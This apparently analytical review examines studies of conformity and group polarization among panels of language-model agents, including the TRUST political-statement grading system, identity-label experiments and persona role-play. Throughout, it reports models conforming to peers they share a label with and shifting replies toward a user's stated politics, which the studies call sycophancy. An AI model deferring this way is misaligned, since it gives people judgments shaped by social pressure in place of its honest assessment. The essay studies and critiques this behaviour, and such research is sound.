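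They then kept the peers' label fixed and changed what they told the model about itself. When the majority was wrong and lacked the credential, models told they had it conformed 2.9% of the time, and models told they also lacked it conformed 11.8% of the time. The majority was equally doubtful in both cases, so the difference must come from whether the model shared its status.

A model's name on an answer could trigger two separate effects. An agent running on Qwen that sees the name GPT may respond to GPT's reputation, to the fact that GPT isn't Qwen, or to both. Showing or hiding names in a panel doesn't separate these effects. To do so, researchers would need to keep the name on the answer the same and vary what they tell the agent about its own model.

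### What kind of explanation fits

The pool of arguments the models saw can't explain these differences, since the peers in Soffer and colleagues' study gave no arguments, and the agents in Choi and colleagues' study saw the same kind of answers with and without labels.

In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, labels had less effect when the model was given room to reason. This counts against one possible defense of the theory, that a label may prompt a model to think up reasons on behalf of its own group. If it did, room to reason should strengthen the labels' effect. Burnstein and Vinokur defended the theory in a similar way when people shifted after seeing only others' choices. The result isn't decisive, since a model may process reasons without writing them down.

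Labels could still work alongside arguments. The pool of arguments would determine which ones a model can weigh, and the label would change how much weight each one gets, as when town councillors discount whatever the other side says.

Soffer and colleagues' results resemble self-categorization much more closely. The models followed their own group and resisted the other, as Abrams and colleagues' subjects did. Meaningless colors were enough to produce the effect, and the models followed their own group more when an outsider was present. Choi and colleagues' results fit less well. Their labels distinguished an agent from its peers but didn't place either in a group, and most of the agents leaned toward the peers.

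Similar behavior doesn't show a similar cause, however. Some of Asch's subjects who went along with the majority told him afterward that they had known it was wrong but didn't want to look foolish. Others said they had decided that so many people couldn't be mistaken (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014, *The line between conformity and resistance*). In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the scripted peers never saw the language model's answer, so it had no audience to look foolish in front of. Its situation was closer to answering in private, where Abrams and colleagues found that people follow their own group less.

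Soffer and colleagues think the most likely source is the models' training text, which is full of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. Another possible source is their prompt, which tells the model that it is taking part in a study, lists the answers of numbered participants, and then announces the model's turn. This setup resembles Asch's experiment and its successors, which are among the best-known in psychology, and a model trained on descriptions of them might continue the text the way those experiments usually go. One way to check would be to present the same answers and labels as something other than a psychology study, such as colleagues' comments on a draft.

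If models had something like a person's attachment to a group, we could expect panels of them to show the rest of the human pattern, including polarization. *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference* (Hogg, Turner and Davidson, 1990) treats polarization as conformity to a polarized norm. But a learned association between a label and agreement might produce only conformity. Neither of these experiments can show which it is, because their questions had right answers and did not ask for opinions on a scale. A test would need to use such a scale and check whether agents facing another group move past their own group's average.

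## The TRUST study of same-model and mixed-model panels

The agents in TRUST, the system Dietrich studied, score political statements on a scale. Their scores could become more extreme as well as more alike, so TRUST could in principle show group polarization.

### How TRUST works

TRUST grades each political statement's democratic quality from A to E. First, a fact-checker running on Gemini 2.5 Flash reports on the statement's claims. Three agents, called advocates, then read the report and score the statement from −2 to +2 on three aspects: factual argument (Logos), respect for opponents and social groups (Ethos), and emotional appeal (Pathos). One advocate is prompted to be critical, one to be balanced and one to be charitable.

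Each advocate scores the statement alone. The advocates go on to a second round only if their scores differ by more than a set threshold. In that round, each sees the other two advocates' scores and reasoning and can revise its own. A fixed formula turns the final scores into a grade.

TRUST normally uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critical advocate, GPT-5.2 as the balanced one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the charitable one. According to Dietrich's *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), which sets out the design, TRUST mixes models to avoid the biases of relying on a single model. For the experiment, Dietrich also ran three same-model panels, one each with Claude, Gemini and GPT in all three roles. Each of the four panels scored 30 statements on subjects such as the minimum wage and rent control, and scored each statement five times.

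The fact-checker's report to the advocates included the name of its model, and in the second round the advocates also saw their peers' scores with the names of the peers' models. Dietrich compared runs with every model name visible to runs that hid only the peers' model names, and to runs that hid the fact-checker's as well. The advocates' role labels stayed visible in all runs, so the critical peer was always identifiable.

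### The index

For each revised score, Dietrich calculates

signal = (second score − first score) × direction of the peers.

The direction is +1 if the average of the peers' first scores is higher than the advocate's first score, and −1 if it is lower. A positive signal therefore means the advocate moved toward its peers.

Dietrich's worked example comes from the mixed panel and uses the statement that raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour would reduce poverty without significant job losses. For factual argument, GPT gave the statement 0, Gemini −1 and Claude 0. GPT's peers averaged −0.5, below its own score, so their direction was −1. In the second round GPT lowered its score to −1, a change of −1, and the signal was (−1) × (−1) = +1. If GPT had raised its score to +1 instead, the signal would have been −1.

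The index averages these signals. Dietrich calls it the Identity Bias Coefficient, after a measure by Choi and colleagues that is the difference between results with and without labels. The TRUST index, however, is calculated from a single set of runs and includes movement toward peers for any reason. Only the difference between its values with names visible and with names hidden can measure the effect of the names.

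### The results

| Panel | Index, all names visible | Index, all names hidden | Effect of all names | Effect of peers' names alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 | −0.009 |
| Gemini | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 | −0.018 |
| GPT | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 | +0.003 |
| Mixed | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 | +0.003 |

Advocates on the three same-model panels moved toward their peers slightly more when all names were visible than when all were hidden, while those on the mixed panel moved slightly less. Scores are whole numbers, so the largest effect, +0.087, is equivalent to one extra one-point move toward the peers in every 11 or 12 scores. The other three effects are each equivalent to a one-point difference in about one of every 30 scores.

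Dietrich attributes the contrast to the fact-checker's name. When all the advocates run on one model, the name supposedly creates a "coherent identity frame" that makes them more responsive to one another. A mixed panel has no shared identity, so Dietrich thinks the name instead helps the different models calibrate their scores against each other, and that hiding it disrupts this coordination. Dietrich concludes that mixed panels are structurally more robust to identity-driven sycophancy.

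Hiding only the peers' names had near-zero effects, which suggests that those names made little difference. Dietrich also argues that this comparison is misleading because the two routes have opposite effects that cancel out. But the fact-checker's name was visible on both sides of the comparison, so it can't have canceled out an effect of the peers' names.

Dietrich's other explanation for these results, that the assigned roles may limit how far the advocates move, is more convincing. An advocate told to be critical would be abandoning its role if it moved far toward a charitable peer. In the three panels for which Dietrich gives separate figures, the critical advocate's scores for factual argument moved toward its peers' scores by only 0.000 to 0.100 on average.

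### How much could be chance

None of the effects reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, and Dietrich calls them directional estimates. For the GPT panel, the standard deviations are 0.268 with names visible and 0.240 with names hidden. If we treat the five runs as the sample, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.268²/5 + 0.240²/5) ≈ 0.16.

The largest effect in the study, +0.087, is about half of that.

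Three advocates scoring the same statement five times don't provide 15 independent pieces of evidence about how names affect scores, so counting every score in a run as a separate observation would make the standard error much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to account for this by grouping related observations into clusters. Here the natural cluster is the statement, which leaves at most 30 clusters per panel.

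The study also includes an accidental check on its own noise. Both comparisons included runs with every name visible, under the same conditions, so the results of these runs should differ only by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of comparison a null test, because the true difference is zero and any gap shows how noisy the measurement is.

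| Panel | Names visible, first comparison | Names visible, second comparison | Gap | Reported effect of all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.019 | +0.030 |
| Gemini | 0.407 | 0.469 | 0.062 | +0.037 |
| GPT | 0.644 | 0.653 | 0.009 | +0.087 |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.391 | 0.037 | −0.031 |

For the Gemini and mixed panels, repeating the same set-up changed the index more than hiding the names did. For the Claude panel, repeating the set-up changed it about two-thirds as much as hiding the names did. The GPT panel was the only one where hiding the names had a much larger effect than repeating the set-up, and with only one repeat, the small difference between its runs may be due to chance.

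The choice of baseline changes the direction of one result. If we compare the runs with all names hidden with the first set of visible runs instead of the second, the effects are +0.012 for Claude, −0.025 for Gemini, +0.078 for GPT and −0.068 for the mixed panel. The mixed panel's effect becomes larger, but the effects for the three same-model panels no longer have the same sign.

Dietrich's main evidence is that the effect had the same sign in all three same-model panels and the opposite sign in the mixed panel. If each effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, this pattern would occur by chance one time in eight. The three hypotheses Dietrich set out to test were about kinds of statement, not about mixing models, so the contrast appears to have emerged from the results. It also does not hold for the ten statements about contentious US politics, where the effect was positive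 for Claude and GPT but close to zero or slightly negative for Gemini and the mixed panel.

### Whose name the advocates saw

The fact-checker ran on Gemini in every panel, so its model name matched all three advocates only on the Gemini panel. It matched none of them on the Claude and GPT panels, and only the critical advocate on the mixed panel. If a shared identity caused the effect, the Gemini panel should show it most clearly, but the effect on the GPT panel was more than twice as large as on the Gemini panel.

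A more direct comparison makes the problem worse. Dietrich's two sets of anonymized runs both hid the peers' names and differed only in whether the fact-checker's name was visible. Subtracting one index from the other therefore gives the effect of the fact-checker's name alone: +0.022 for Claude, −0.007 for Gemini, +0.075 for GPT and −0.071 for the mixed panel. The effect is almost zero for Gemini, the only panel where the name was a shared identity.

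A possible defense, based on self-categorization theory, is that Gemini's name might make GPT advocates more aware of being a group of GPTs, much as an outsider's presence made Soffer and colleagues' models follow their own group more. But the advocates would have to know that they share a model, and GPT's effect was nearly as large when the peers' names were hidden (+0.075) as when they were visible (+0.087).

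The advocates might still recognize one another by their writing. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Dietrich gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 anonymized analyses of political statements and asked which of four models had written each one. Claude was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A much smaller model, trained on examples, almost perfectly identified which model had written each analysis of new statements. One phrase that identifies GPT-5.2, "not verifiable as stated", also appears in its first-round answer about the minimum wage.

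This doesn't show that advocates recognize their peers while doing another task, without being asked to or given a list of candidates. If they do, hiding the names removes only part of the identity information, and the study underestimates the effect of identity. Such recognition would not explain why an outside fact-checker's name mattered more than a shared one.

The name may simply have changed how much the advocates trusted the fact-check. They read the fact-check before giving their first scores, so hiding its author could also change those scores and, as a result, which statements went on to a second round. The visible and hidden runs may therefore differ in what the advocates disagreed about as well as how they responded to disagreement.

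### Is the mixed panel more robust?

Dietrich lists lower baseline sycophancy as one advantage of the mixed panel. With names visible, though, the mixed panel's advocates moved toward their peers by 0.391 on average, more than those on the Claude panel (0.239) but less than those on the Gemini and GPT panels.

We would expect a panel with one advocate from each model to score near the average of the three same-model panels. With all names visible, that average is 0.454, which is 0.06 higher than the mixed panel's score. The mixed panel was also below the average in both sets of runs from the first comparison, by 0.07 and 0.08, but was 0.02 above it when all names were hidden. Mixing models may therefore slightly reduce movement toward peers. The choice of model matters much more, since the Claude and GPT panels differ by 0.41.

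The mixed panel also reached consensus most often, which Dietrich counts as another advantage. But advocates who start out disagreeing reach consensus by moving toward one another, and Dietrich's index treats that movement as sycophancy. Whether the agreement is good depends on the advocates' reasons for moving, which neither the index nor the consensus rate measures.

Dietrich also tested only one mixed panel, although three models can fill three roles in six ways. The assignment probably matters, because models differ in how well they keep to a role. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), Dietrich used another model to classify the stance of 450 texts by the mixed panel's advocates, from runs with names visible. It classified only 15 of the charitable advocate's 150 texts as charitable, with 66 as balanced and 69 as critical. The critical advocate kept to its role in 80% of its texts, and the balanced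 advocate in 89%.

This was partly because the prompt told advocates that the fact-check always took precedence. When a new prompt asked the charitable advocate to look for a valid core even in a refuted statement, 39% of Claude's texts on English statements were charitable, compared with 67% of Mistral Large's. A mixed panel can therefore differ from a same-model panel because of which model plays which role, even if mixing models has no effect of its own.

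Dietrich's idea that names help a mixed panel coordinate also conflicts with more direct evidence. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) found that visible names split mixed groups into factions and cut their success at cooperative games from 96% to 81%. Agents that divide by model would also move less toward peers from other companies, so the mixed panel's small negative effect, if real, could reflect division instead of better judgment.

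### Movement without influence

An advocate can move toward its peers without being influenced by them. In the worked example, GPT might have lowered its score because Gemini's reasoning persuaded it, because it deferred to Gemini, or because it would have given a different score the second time anyway. Dietrich did not have advocates rescore statements without seeing their peers' responses, so the study can't separate these possibilities.

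The third is serious. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions, then had them reconsider the questions they had disagreed on, without any information about their peers. The copies changed 37% of their answers. Across models, the rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Random changes in score move advocates toward their peers on average, because the second round happens only when the first scores differ. Suppose three advocates ignore one another and score each statement 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their first scores are 0, 0 and 1, so they go to a second round and score at random again. Their second scores average 0.5, so the two advocates at 0 rise by 0.5 on average and the one at 1 falls by 0.5. All three have moved toward their peers on average, which gives an index of 0.5 even though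 no advocate influenced another.

This is regression to the mean, as among the Finns selected for their strong views on immigration. The value of 0.5 is higher than the index of three of the four TRUST panels with names visible. Real advocates are less random, so the problem is presumably smaller in practice, but Dietrich's runs provide no way to measure it. GPT's high index therefore doesn't show that GPT is more sycophantic than Claude. Regression to the mean distorts the estimate of the names' effect less, because it should raise the index by about the same amount in visible and hidden runs.

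### Why the index cannot detect polarization

The index measures an advocate's movement relative to its peers, while polarization is movement of the whole panel's average. Suppose three advocates rate a statement 0, +1 and +2. The advocate at +1 is excluded from the calculation because its peers also average +1, so there is no direction toward them. The peer average is above the advocate at 0 and below the advocate at +2.

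If all three advocates end at +1, the lowest rises by 1 and the highest falls by 1. Both signals are +1, the index is 1, and the average stays at +1. If all three end at +2, the end of the scale, the lowest rises by 2 and the highest does not move. The signals are then +2 and 0, and the index is again 1, even though the average has risen from +1 to +2.

| Start | End | Average | Signals | Index | What happened |
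|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, +1, +2 | +1, +1, +1 | +1 → +1 | +1, none, +1 | 1 | Convergence only |
| 0, +1, +2 | +2, +2, +2 | +1 → +2 | +2, none, 0 | 1 | Convergence and polarization |
| 0, +1, +2 | 0, 0, 0 | +1 → 0 | 0, none, +2 | 1 | Convergence and depolarization |
| 0, +1, +1 | +2, +2, +2 | +0.67 → +2 | +2, −1, −1 | 0 | Convergence and polarization |

The first three rows have the same index because the two signals always add up to how much the gap between the outer advocates has closed. That gap closes by 2 points wherever on the scale they meet.

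In the last row, every advocate ends further out than any of them began, like the town councillors who shared their arguments for a tram line. Because the two advocates at +1 had a peer at 0, their rise to +2 counts in the index as movement away from their peers. This cancels the third advocate's movement toward its peers, so the index is 0 even though the panel polarized strongly.

Therefore, even if the index really is higher for the same-model panels, that is not evidence that they polarized. A simple way to check for polarization would be to compare each panel's average score before and after the second round, using the same scores that go into the index.

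### Which panels reach the second round

Even with that comparison, the study would leave out the cases most relevant to Sunstein's theory, which concerns like-minded groups. When three advocates all give a statement +1, TRUST stops after the first round because their scores are so close. The advocates never see one another's reasons, so they cannot push each other to +2.

The GPT panel was the most like-minded on some subjects. On one group of ten statements, its members did not disagree enough in any run to trigger a second round, so its index comes from at most 20 of the 30 statements. Dietrich sees this as a weakness of GPT, because TRUST needs genuine disagreement between roles. Those ten statements would have been the most useful to discuss in a study of polarization.

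The topics of those statements are unclear. The list published with the TRUST study describes the group as clearly ideological, but it doesn't include the minimum-wage statement from the worked example. That statement is on the list in *When Roles Fail*, where the corresponding group covers economic and social policy.

Even on the same-model panels, the advocates had three different roles, and the discussion continued only if their scores differed. If the scores put advocates on opposite sides, the closest human comparison is a group with opposing members. In other cases the advocates may have leaned the same way by different amounts, as in the minimum-wage example, where one scored −1 and the other two scored 0.

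## Do language models with a shared leaning become more extreme?

TRUST stops the discussion when its advocates already agree closely, so it can't show whether like-minded agents make one another more extreme. Xuan Liu and colleagues come closer to testing this in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, which repeats Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with language models in place of students.

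### The students' experiment, with agents

Liu and colleagues ran eight groups each on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B, and varied the wording of the instructions. Each group had four participants running on the same model, with assigned starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the students' scale from −3 to +3. The participants discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave its own final rating. The shift is the average final rating minus the starting average of 1.5, so a positive shift means polarization.

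The groups did not polarize. Their average shift was −0.09, slightly toward the middle. The standard deviation across the 24 groups was 0.56, for a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% interval from about −0.33 to +0.15. The French students' ratings of de Gaulle had risen by 0.28 on the same scale. People in one-sided groups still became more extreme in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), moving 0.32 points further from neutral on a scale with a maximum of 3. Both of these shifts are above the interval, so the experiment was large enough to detect an average shift of the size found in people, at least for these models and this procedure.

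None of the three sets of starting ratings tested in earlier trial runs led to polarization. Groups that started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 agreed on a position 0.58 points nearer the middle than their starting average. The later figure of −0.09 comes from individual ratings and more varied instructions. The wording matters a good deal, since one description of the participants produced a shift of −0.44 by itself.

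Most groups converged on a compromise instead of polarizing. In 21 of the 24 groups, the final average was between 1 and 2, as were 69% of the individual ratings.

The groups also agreed after an average of only 2.5 speaking turns. In a typical group of four, at least one participant never spoke, so there was little opportunity to exchange arguments. The choice of models is another limitation. The researchers started with seven candidates and kept those whose groups left room for the average to move either way, which would exclude any model whose groups always went to the end of the scale.

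### What the added rules changed

Liu and colleagues then added one sentence to every participant's instructions and compared each group with a matching one that lacked the sentence.

| Rule added | Predicted effect on the shift | Change in the shift | Speaking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5 |
| Conformity: would rather not hold the group up | Lower | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| Persuasive arguments: agrees more easily with new arguments | Higher | +0.19 | 2.3 |
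| Value expression: prefers honesty to a middle position | Higher | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Fact framing: the question is one of fact | Higher | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Involvement: cares about the question | Higher | −0.08 | 3.8 |

Only the conformity rule had an "established" effect, meaning that the 90% interval lay entirely on the predicted side of zero. The rule moved groups toward the middle. The starting ratings were 0, 1, 2 and 3, so there was no majority to give in to, and participants trying to avoid delaying the group had good reason to compromise.

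The persuasive-arguments rule narrowly missed the same standard. The paper's figures imply an interval of about −0.02 to +0.40 for persuasive arguments and −0.43 to −0.03 for conformity. The evidence for the two effects is almost equally strong, so the experiment doesn't show that only conformity affects agents. With five rules, there was also up to a one in four chance that at least one would pass by luck. Even if the persuasive-arguments estimate of +0.19 is exactly right, the rule would only raise the average shift from −0.09 to +0.10, about a third of the students' shift on de Gaulle.

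The value-expression rule more than doubled the amount of discussion but hardly changed the ratings. The short discussions may therefore not be the main reason the groups failed to polarize.

The persuasive-arguments rule is also a weak test of the argument-pool model. One version reads: "You find it easier to agree with an argument you have not heard before." The rule makes participants more receptive to new arguments, but it doesn't give them different arguments to share.

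A better test would copy Mäs and Flache's leisure-center experiment. Agents in one group would each receive the same objection but a different supporting argument, while agents in a comparison group would all receive the same supporting arguments. The argument-pool model predicts that only the first group will polarize. *GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this test, and reports that polarization in communities of agents rose substantially when some agents received arguments for their own stances.

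### Whether copies of a model have anything to tell each other

What the argument-pool model predicts for copies of one model depends on how often they think of the same arguments.

Suppose a model can produce six arguments for the tram line and three against. Each of four copies thinks of any given argument with probability *q*, and then they share everything. Before the discussion, an agent has on average 6*q* arguments for the line and 3*q* against, for a sum of 3*q*. Afterward, an argument is missing only if all four copies failed to think of it, so the average sum is

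3 × (1 − (1 − *q*)⁴).

| Chance of thinking of each argument | New arguments each agent receives | Average sum before | Average sum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Copies that nearly always think of the same arguments should barely move. Copies that each think of half the arguments could polarize strongly.

This prediction depends on adding up the arguments, whereas Mäs and Flache's version divides the sum by the number of arguments. The average opinion in the example is then one-third both before and after discussion, because a random sample of the model's arguments has, on average, the same proportion in favor as the full set. Copies with unusual samples move toward one-third as they exchange arguments, so the group converges without polarizing.

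The groups in the students' agent experiment show roughly this pattern, but the researchers assigned the groups' ratings, and those ratings may not have been based on arguments.

Giving each agent a different prompt could make the unshared arguments one-sided. If each agent must defend the tram line on behalf of a different group of residents, the agents will bring different arguments, nearly all of them favorable. However, such prompts also specify what the agents should conclude.

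### What happens to facts during discussion

In the examples so far, discussion spreads each member's arguments to the whole group. *The Deliberative Illusion* suggests that panels of language models also lose much of what their members knew. Herun Wan and colleagues took 1,754 moral dilemmas and news issues and split the background of each into short factual statements. They gave each agent some of the facts and a yes-or-no stance, then tracked which facts appeared in the agents' answers over three rounds. The agents in a panel normally all ran on the same model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5).

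By the third round, the panels had lost between 22% and 72% of the facts that mattered most to the issue, depending on the model, the kind of issue and who could read whose answers. Some of this loss would have happened without discussion. On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents that worked alone for three rounds lost 19.2% of these facts, compared with 67.8% when all the agents read one another's answers. The surviving facts tended to be more general than the lost ones.

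These figures cover the panel as a whole. Individual agents' scores fell further, but they are harder to interpret because an agent loses points for adopting its peers' facts as well as for dropping its own. For example, an agent that keeps its four original facts and adds four from its peers scores 50%.

The agents' stances also became more alike. Wan and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is highest when a panel splits evenly between yes and no and zero when everyone agrees, and found that it fell from round to round. This is evidence of convergence, but the experiment couldn't test for polarization because the agents started on opposite sides and could only take a yes or no stance. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but made little difference to the loss of facts.

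Losing facts could strengthen or weaken polarization in a like-minded panel. The group should become more favorable to the tram line if the councillors' objections drop out of the discussion, but stay closer to its starting position if the lost facts are supporting arguments that only one member knew. Wan and colleagues did not classify facts by the side they supported, so their results don't show which kind of loss is more common.

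Copies of a small model also seem to make most of their new arguments early. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on Llama-3.2-3B held 362 debates, and their arguments were most varied in the first round. Their final positions were already very similar after three rounds, with a convergence score of 0.88, and extending the debates to seven rounds raised the score only to 0.89.

### Large groups that became more extreme

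Some larger groups of agents did move toward the extremes. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), 100 agents discussed whether AI should have human rights. Their stances ranged from −2 (it absolutely must) to +2 (it absolutely must not), with 20 agents starting at each of the five levels. Each agent was given one of ten reasons written for its stance. In each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and updated its own.

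In the more closed setting, an agent at +1 was about 15 times as likely to encounter a given agent at +2 as one at −2. Agents running on GPT-4 split into two extreme camps, with 55 at +2 and 45 at −2 on average. The group's average hardly moved, from 0 to +0.2. In the more open setting, almost all of them ended at +2. This large shift in the average was not group polarization, because the group had no initial leaning to strengthen.

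In another of Ohagi's experiments, 60% of the agents started at −1 and 10% at each of the other stances, so the group leaned negative, with an average of −0.5. In the open setting, all of them ended at −2. This is group polarization, and the model's own preference probably doesn't explain it, since agents using the same model had gone to the opposite extreme when they started evenly spread across the stances. In the closed setting, the agents formed two camps, but nearly 80% ended at −2, so the average also moved toward that extreme.

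The cause is less clear. Even the open setting made agents somewhat more likely to encounter others who held their own view more strongly, so agents could have become more extreme merely by copying their peers. But Ohagi also estimated that a GPT-4 agent's new stance was roughly 0.724 times its old stance plus 0.526 times its peers' average. The two weights would add up to 1 if agents were only averaging, but they add up to 1.25, which implies that an agent at +1 would tend to move beyond +1 even if all its peers were also at +1. This is only a rough approximation, since stances had to be whole numbers, but it suggests that the agents did more than copy their peers.

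Ohagi's agents could also share different reasons with one another, and their later reasons often combined several earlier ones. Liu and colleagues did not give their agents different arguments, and those agents did not polarize. The argument-pool model would predict this pattern, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the model explains it.

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents choose whether to keep talking to the partners they met. At the start, 40% were neutral and the rest were spread around the middle. The neutral share fell to 22.5% on party loyalty, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control, as left-leaning and right-leaning camps formed. The left-leaning camp was larger at first, but the two were about equal when the researchers had agents check their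 answers for consistency with their stated opinions. In that version the population split, but its average would have stayed near the middle.

The camps formed only when agents could choose their contacts. In a random or fixed network, one side dominated. Mäs and Flache's much simpler agents also split into camps only when they strongly preferred similar partners. Agents on a small debate panel usually read all their peers' answers, so these camps are a poor guide to how such a panel will behave.

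Piao and colleagues also found that agents became more extreme when their neighbors held the same view more strongly, which could be conformity. Sharing an opinion did not always strengthen it, though. In pairs of agents with identical opinions, right-leaning agents sometimes switched sides after a single exchange, but left-leaning agents did not.

### Becoming more extreme without discussion

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compared groups of agents that discussed a topic with groups that did not. In the discussion groups, ten agents, all running the same model, discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and answered a six-item survey after each round. Scores ran from −1 (against) to +1 (for). In the comparison groups, agents answered the surveys and saw their own earlier answers, but nothing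 from their peers.

In groups of five committed supporters and five committed opponents, the supporters running on GPT-4.1 moved from +0.67 to +0.91, as a polarizing like-minded subgroup would. But the whole group's opinions ended up more spread out without discussion (standard deviation 0.85) than with it (0.75), so GPT-4.1's agents evidently tend to move apart on their own, and discussion restrained them slightly. Ohagi compared only different kinds of discussion, so some of the outward movement in those experiments could also have come from the agents' own tendency to move apart.

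Newer models were more likely to converge. In committed groups of Claude Opus 5 agents, the final standard deviation was 0.41 without discussion and 0.18 with it, and a fifth of the agents in the discussions crossed to the other side. When the agents were less committed, they converged about as much without discussion as with it.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also gave the less committed agents group labels based on their initial stances. With these labels, the spread of opinion among GPT-4.1's agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which the researchers call polarization. Yet the spread rose to 0.60 without any discussion and fell to 0.34 after an ordinary discussion. The labels may therefore have kept the agents from converging rather than driven them apart.

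None of these groups was like-minded. In another experiment, every agent started at 0, and no group polarized in 30 rounds. But because the agents had no initial leaning, this experiment couldn't show whether discussion strengthens one.

### Role-players from the same party

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) formed groups of 35 agents, all prompted to play Democrats or all prompted to play Republicans. They asked the agents eight factual questions, such as the unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each agent saw the average estimate of four others from its party and could then revise its own.

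Human Republicans tend to give higher estimates of that unemployment rate than Democrats, and both overestimate it. Groups running on ChatGPT became more accurate after discussion, whereas simple amplification of a shared leaning would have pushed the Republican groups' estimates even higher. Across all questions and both parties, the ChatGPT groups' average error fell by 7.59 percentage points, measured as a share of the correct answer. Human groups in the same experiment had improved by 33.16 points. When agents had to reason step by step, the improvement was only 1.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A second model, Vicuna-33B, showed no clear improvement either way.

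The agents saw only numbers, so they had no new arguments to learn from. Errors shrank on questions where agents with more accurate first estimates revised them less. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and three agents estimate 5, 9 and 10, for an average of 8. If the first stays at 5 and the other two move halfway toward their peers' average, they end at 8.25 and 8.5, and the group's average falls to 7.25. Friedkin describes this kind of unequal influence, which here made the estimates more accurate. The role-playing agents also differed much less by party than people do, so they had less of a leaning to amplify.

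A group's average can also move in a consistent direction without polarization. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas in groups than alone, accepting harm to one person more readily if it helped several. This shift would be polarization only if the models already leaned toward accepting the harm when alone.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of a shared political leaning in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They paired 40 simulated Republicans with one another, had them debate issues such as gun violence and illegal immigration, and repeatedly asked them to rate how serious the problem was. The simulated Republicans became more moderate, moving toward the model's own leaning, whereas the like-minded conservatives in Colorado Springs had become more conservative.

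## Role-players without lasting opinions

Taubenfeld and colleagues' simulated Republicans had two leanings, one from their prompt and one from the underlying model. People in polarization experiments normally arrive with their own opinions, but with a role-player, researchers have to distinguish the position the prompt assigns, the position the agent states, and the underlying model's own leaning.

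Taubenfeld and colleagues measured the model's prior by adding an agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". On gun violence, racism and climate change, this agent leaned toward the Democrats' view. Suppose it rates the seriousness of gun violence at 8 out of 10, while a Republican role-player starts at 3. If the role-player says 5 after a discussion, it may have responded to a good argument, or its answer may have drifted from the role toward the prior.

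The argument-pool model requires members to hold a position before they talk, have arguments of their own, weigh new ones, and retain what they learn. A role-player can fail at any of these.

### A position before the discussion

A prompt can give an agent a starting position. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models left-wing, centrist or right-wing personas and had them comment on news about policy dilemmas. The persona explained 11% to 25% of the variation in how far left or right the comments leaned.

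The researchers also told the models about a user's political identity or opinion, which moved the comments toward or away from the user's side. The models' own personas explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of these shifts. Although a persona changed a model's starting position, it had little effect on how easily the model moved. We would expect strong partisans to be harder to move than centrists, so assigned positions seem less firm than real ones. However, the experiment tested only single replies to a user, and agents might respond differently to one another.

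On moral questions, an assigned political view may barely affect a model's answer. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, hobbies and political ideology. Eight models played every persona and rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. Ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the ratings. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas in 17 of the scenarios.

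Xiao and colleagues call this loss of variety "persona collapse". A panel with a liberal and a conservative role-player may therefore be like-minded without the researchers noticing. The 0.5% figure probably understates how much ideology could matter with a simpler prompt, because this one included 25 other attributes and many ethical scenarios have little to do with politics.

### Arguments and their weight

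If a role-player's position comes from its prompt, another agent could refute all its arguments without giving it a reason to abandon its role.

The agents in Qian's committees had no assigned views, but their answers were also only loosely tied to their reasons. Qian asked two of the models how much they agreed with their own earlier statements after reading either a peer's reply or neutral filler of about the same length. In 46 of the 55 comparisons where the peer had objected, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating was "completely agree" after the filler and "mostly agree" after the objection, so the model was responding to the objection's content. But it was still very likely to choose the same survey answer. The other model, Inkling, hardly changed even its rating.

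Stronger opposition made little difference. When Qian secretly instructed one agent to argue against its opponent's central point, the opponent changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

Even so, the models may be able to learn from an argument. Qian points out that the members of a committee work from the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so they seldom have anything new to tell each other. In one debate, an agent changed its answer after a peer explained how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had missed. The argument-pool model predicts this kind of change when an agent hears an argument it hadn't considered.

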